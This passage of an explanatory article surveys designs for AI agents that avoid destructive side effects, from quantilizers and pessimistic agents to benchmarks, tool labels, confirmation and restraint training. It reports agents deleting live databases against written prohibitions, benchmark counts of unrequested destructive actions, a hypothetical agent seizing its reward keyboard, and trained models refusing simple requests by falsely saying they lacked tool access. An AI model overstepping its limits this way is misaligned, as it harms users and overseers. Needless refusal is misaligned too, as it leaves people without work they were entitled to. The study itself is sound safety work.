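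The agent also cannot be built as described, because it would have to weigh an enormous class of world-models and plan through every possible future under each one it kept. Cohen and Hutter say it is computationally tractable only when the class of models is very simple, though they hope it will inspire practical approximations.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could help with uncertainty about the reward itself. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might have two models of its reward, one in which it is the number typed and one in which it is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that seized the keyboard would do very well under the first model and badly under the second. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument isn't conclusive.

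### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to mistakes in the stated reward. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere. The agent assumes that a designer whose true reward is $r$ would state the reward $\tilde r$ with probability

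$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\kappa V(\tilde r;\, r)},$$

where $V(\tilde r; r)$ is how much true reward an agent following $\tilde r$ would earn in the original situations, and $\kappa$ measures how carefully the designer chose. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are likely.

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a robot to fetch a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths where it can. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. On those maps, the robot would behave the same way whatever value she gave lava, so her reward is almost no evidence of how she would want the robot to treat it. In the experiment, an agent that took the stated reward literally often crossed lava on new maps. An agent that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned cautiously across them mostly went around it.

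This caution depends on pessimistic planning as well as on the inference. Suppose a designer wrote the woodland manager's reward for a spruce plantation, and it gives 3 units for each tree felled. In the old wood the trees carry lichens, and the manager concludes that destroying the lichens on a tree might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. Felling the tree is still worth 3 on average, so the manager spares it only if it plans for the worst case, which is −7. It would spare a tree covered in an unfamiliar and worthless mould for the same reason. The method also needs some measurement that differs between trees with and without lichens, since otherwise the manager wouldn't notice anything new.

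### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based agents aim for a target set by the designer, such as an average of 6 loads of timber, rather than maximising any measure of how the world turns out. This differs from satisficing, because an agent told to get at least 6 loads might still fell every tree.

The basic method first calculates the lowest and highest average totals the agent could achieve. Suppose next year is equally likely to be dry, when the manager could fell up to 20 loads, or wet, when it could fell up to 10. Its average can be anything from 0 to 15, and the target of 6 is 40% of the way up this range. Once the manager knows which kind of year it is, it aims for the same fraction of the new range, which is 8 loads in a dry year and 4 in a wet one, so the average is still 6. If no single plan meets the target, the agent can choose at random between one that falls short and one that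 goes over, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.

The method provably meets any target within the achievable range if the world is finite, no state recurs, and the agent's model of the world is correct. The agent calculates one step at a time, so unlike a quantilizer that chooses among complete plans, it doesn't have to compare every possible plan.

The guarantee covers only the average. A manager that felled everything 40% of the time and nothing the rest of the time would also average 6 loads. Designers therefore need a further rule, such as an impact measure or a preference for familiar actions or for plans whose results vary little. Many policies usually meet a target, so the rule can choose among them, whereas often only one policy achieves the maximum.

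A modest target can protect things the designer left out. In Neth's example, maximising timber wiped out the wildlife and left a total value of 4.25. An agent aiming for 3.4 units of timber could produce them using only spare resources, leaving wildlife at its starting level of 3 and the total at 6.4. But any target above about 3.58 would require the agent to reduce wildlife, and a designer who hadn't thought about wildlife could not know that. Even a low target can do harm if the agent takes all its timber from the oldest oaks.

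### What the limits cost

These designs give up some performance even when the stated goal is correct. A quantilizer usually passes over the best action it knows of, and an aspiration-based agent stops at its target. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. They expect their own, milder pessimism to do less harm. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could still exploit any pattern it was more than 99% sure of, and they think people miss many such patterns. However, they have proved only that the agent eventually matches its mentor.

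A more serious objection is that people want very capable AI for things that ordinary behaviour doesn't achieve. Choosing among the best 1% of ordinary actions may be fine for stacking blocks, but not for curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary plans would succeed, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about $p$ or less to be confident of drawing a successful one. If a fraction $d$ would be disastrous, the bound on the risk of disaster is then at least about $d/p$.

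So if one plan in a thousand would cure ash disease and one in a million would be disastrous, the risk is at most about 1 in 1,000. If only one plan in a billion would cure the disease, the bound rules out nothing. **The guarantee is useful only when success is much more common than disaster among ordinary actions.**

MIRI mentions one possible way round this, "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain. The agent could then be more inventive elsewhere, but the designer would have to know which domain to protect.

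Another reply is that ordinary steps can add up to extraordinary results. Curing a disease takes many experiments, and each might be one that a good researcher could well have run. But a quantilizer that chooses each experiment separately loses its protection against harmful combinations, as the manager did when it felled the six plots. People could check the work as it progressed, but that would use up the expert time that the design was meant to save. Taylor and colleagues warn that if safety methods don't work for more capable systems, a large gap will open between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently.

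## How present-day AI agents handle irreversible actions

Most AI agents in use today are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, run commands and send messages. Their developers try to prevent destructive actions mainly with instructions, permissions, confirmation steps, backups and training.

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent came across mismatched credentials in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before using them on the live system. It then used an access token with very broad permissions to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command that deleted the database and its backups.

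*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that an agent deleted PocketOS's database although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, and Crane began rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions.

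When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed and had not understood the command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model composes such explanations afterwards. But if the agent did guess, it misjudged what the command would do, which it could have checked with little effort. Such a mistake has little to do with the difficulty of evaluating values, since losing the customers' data would obviously be bad.

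In a similar earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. In both cases, the agent violated a written prohibition.

### How often agents do this

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of these reports, 44% concern writing to files, such as replacing real content with made-up data, 39% concern deletion, and 17% concern leaked secrets such as passwords. These figures show what kinds of damage people report, but not how often agents cause damage.

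Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, measured rates on an existing benchmark, in which agents use simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a travel agency. The benchmark's official score depends mainly on whether the service ends up in the right state. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed every action and counted the destructive ones that the task did not call for. They counted an action as destructive if it erased or replaced data, affected someone else (by sending them a message, for instance), transferred money or had a physical effect, such as braking a car. These are the results for four of the models over 200 conversations:

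| Model | Tasks completed | Completed with no unrequested destructive action | Unrequested destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |

Sonnet 5.5 completed five tasks while also doing something destructive that the user hadn't requested, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, did the same in 29. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may overlook the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

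Llama-xLAM-2-8B's unrequested destructive actions rose from 48 to 104 when the test left out a function it needed. Models often used a destructive function in place of the missing one. The PocketOS agent also improvised when it hit an obstacle, so tests in which everything works may underestimate the danger. Kovalenko and Redchych had only $100 to spend on commercial models and did not test the larger Claude models.

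Agents also repeat actions when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), leading agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. If the action is a payment, the user pays twice. Giving each request a unique key, so that the service can recognise a repeat, reduced the rate from 28% to 4%.

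### Labelling tools by their effects

One way to make agents more careful is to label each tool with what it does to the world. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use four labels, each with a rule:

| Label | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Working out the date of next Friday | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
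| Write | Moving a calendar event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Deleting an event or sending an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the sender can't make people forget what they have read.

A computer can work out some of the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of *CAREFUL-Bench*'s 128 functions in a simulator and compared the state before and after, which showed that 49 of them changed something. Deciding which of those changes were destructive took judgement, so two people and two Claude models each labelled the 49 functions separately. The four disagreed about 11 of them. For instance, both models labelled overwriting a file's contents as destructive, but the people did not.

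Kovalenko and Redchych settled these disagreements by counting a function as destructive if anyone had labelled it so, much as Naiff and Goel suggested for impact measures. This gave 24 destructive functions. Over all four versions of the test, Haiku 5.5 took 70 unrequested destructive actions by one annotator's labels and 201 by the final labels, though the choice of labels hardly changed the ranking of the models.

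The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. But showing these labels to a model seems to achieve little on its own. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions, none of the eight models they tested completed significantly more or fewer tasks. Unrequested destructive actions fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Kovalenko and Redchych did not test the labels together with an instruction to use them.

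Labels may be more useful to a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. Some of these programs block actions that are hard to reverse, and others give an agent only the permissions its task requires. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent guessed. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its always-on agents, in which users set their own rules and a separate check runs before an agent acts.

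### Asking first

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a user wants an old folder deleted. If the agent is wrong, the user would lose 100 minutes of work, while answering a question takes 1 minute. If the user always answers correctly, asking saves 2 minutes of work on average, so the agent should ask. If a backup would let the user restore the folder in 10 minutes, asking saves only 0.2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead.

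Models rarely ask for permission. In the official benchmark, the simulated user never replies, so an agent that stops to ask fails that part of the task. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Haiku 5.5's average success rate rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but most of the models that rarely asked anything did not improve.

Haiku's questions were mostly about what the user meant. Only 3.8% of its destructive actions came after the user had confirmed them. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, it completed only 6 with every such action confirmed. Unrequested actions are better evidence of carelessness than these missing confirmations, because the user had already requested the required actions. If someone asks an agent to delete a particular file, asking them to confirm usually adds nothing.

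### Copies and undo

An agent that works on a copy can make mistakes without damaging the original, and a service that delays deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Both methods make an action reversible, so the agent needs less evidence before taking it. They also work when the agent doesn't know its action is dangerous.

But a copy of the project folder does not protect anything outside it. In 42% of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, users' own files or secrets. PocketOS did have backups, but the same command erased them because they were stored too close to the database.

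Some effects cannot be undone. For example, restoring a file does not make a leaked password secret again. Even when an action can be undone, this helps only if someone notices the damage in time, and the same study found that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool has done to their files.

### Training on examples of restraint

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach caution directly to a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and a task list, and generated thousands of tasks with correct solutions in which the agent proposes each destructive action and waits for approval. They then trained the model to imitate these solutions, along with public examples of tool use.

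Training raised success on new office tasks of the same kinds from 53% to 99%. Before training, the model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, while the first trained version took none. Training also removed some needless questions. When the user asked the model to cancel an event and said there was no need to check, the untrained model succeeded 32% of the time, compared with at least 96% for every trained version.

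Much of this caution disappeared in an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. Kovalenko and Redchych compared several kinds of training over 547 shop tasks, counting purchases, cancellations and refunds that the agent made without confirmation:

| Training | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Standard examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Effect labels shown and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
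| Added examples of declining when a tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 |
| Added examples of declining when no tool fits | 73.9% | 64 |
| Good and bad actions compared in pairs | 67.1% | 5 |

The standard training made the model more capable in the shop but also more likely to spend money without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to confirm before using particular tools without connecting this to the tools' effects. Showing it the labels helped only a little. Comparing good and bad actions in pairs made the model the most careful, but it completed fewer tasks than the untrained model.

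They also tried an explicit penalty. For each piece of text in a bad action, the training method added a penalty of

$$-\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that piece. The penalty is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 16, but success fell from 83.7% to 62.9%, compared with a model that had the same amount of extra training without the penalty. Unlike attainable utility preservation, this method penalises only the kinds of mistake that the designers put in the training data, and does not measure how much the agent changes the world.

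None of the versions learned to ask when a name was ambiguous. In some tasks, the user wanted to meet someone whose first name matched two contacts. The agent was supposed to ask which one, so even a correct guess counted as a failure. Every version scored 0%, including the untrained one, and the first trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks. The training examples had never rewarded asking in this situation. Benevolence from uncertainty, as lukstafi imagined it, requires an agent that notices its uncertainty and acts on it, and these agents did not do so even when they only had to ask which of two people to invite.

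Training can also produce too much restraint. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals, and a model trained on them answered 374 of 400 simple requests without using the tool provided. In 255 cases, it said it had no access to the tool. Another small model, Falcon3-3B, averaged 0.01 actions per shop task after the training on missing tools, compared with 6.2 after standard training. It broke no safety rules, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

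These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The simulated user also approved any proposal it recognised, even one to delete the wrong thing, so the results don't show how well confirmation catches mistakes.

### The developers' written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants them to behave. The company asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions during long unsupervised tasks, reasoning that mistakes can spread further in them and that the moment before a destructive action is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worth the delay. Because waiting for people can waste a lot of time, it also suggests that Claude make its choices reversible where it can and carry on with other work.

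Another passage in the constitution resembles lukstafi's argument. It asks Claude to be humble about how much it can see, to respect what it has inherited and can't replace, and not to casually break or remake such things.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, illustrated the danger in its 2025 version with a user who asks for a tidy desktop and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Minimising harm is one of the new version's five main values, and includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

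Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, which they could not do under the previous version. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Another rule in the spec tells the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is sensible because an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy would otherwise have no reason to be careful.

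Neither document gives a formula for when to act. The constitution's advice about pausing amounts to weighing the value of an answer against the downside of waiting, but the model has to judge both itself. By contrast, a delay before deletion or a limit on permissions is a fixed rule that works even if the model's judgement is poor, but only for actions its designers foresaw.

The new Model Spec also tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating the work, as an agent could do with a helper to avoid an impact penalty. Under the spec, a model may point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's reason is that a model takes the choice away from someone when it privately decides what they really want. Christiano's and Leake's proposals would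 have an AI act on this kind of prediction.
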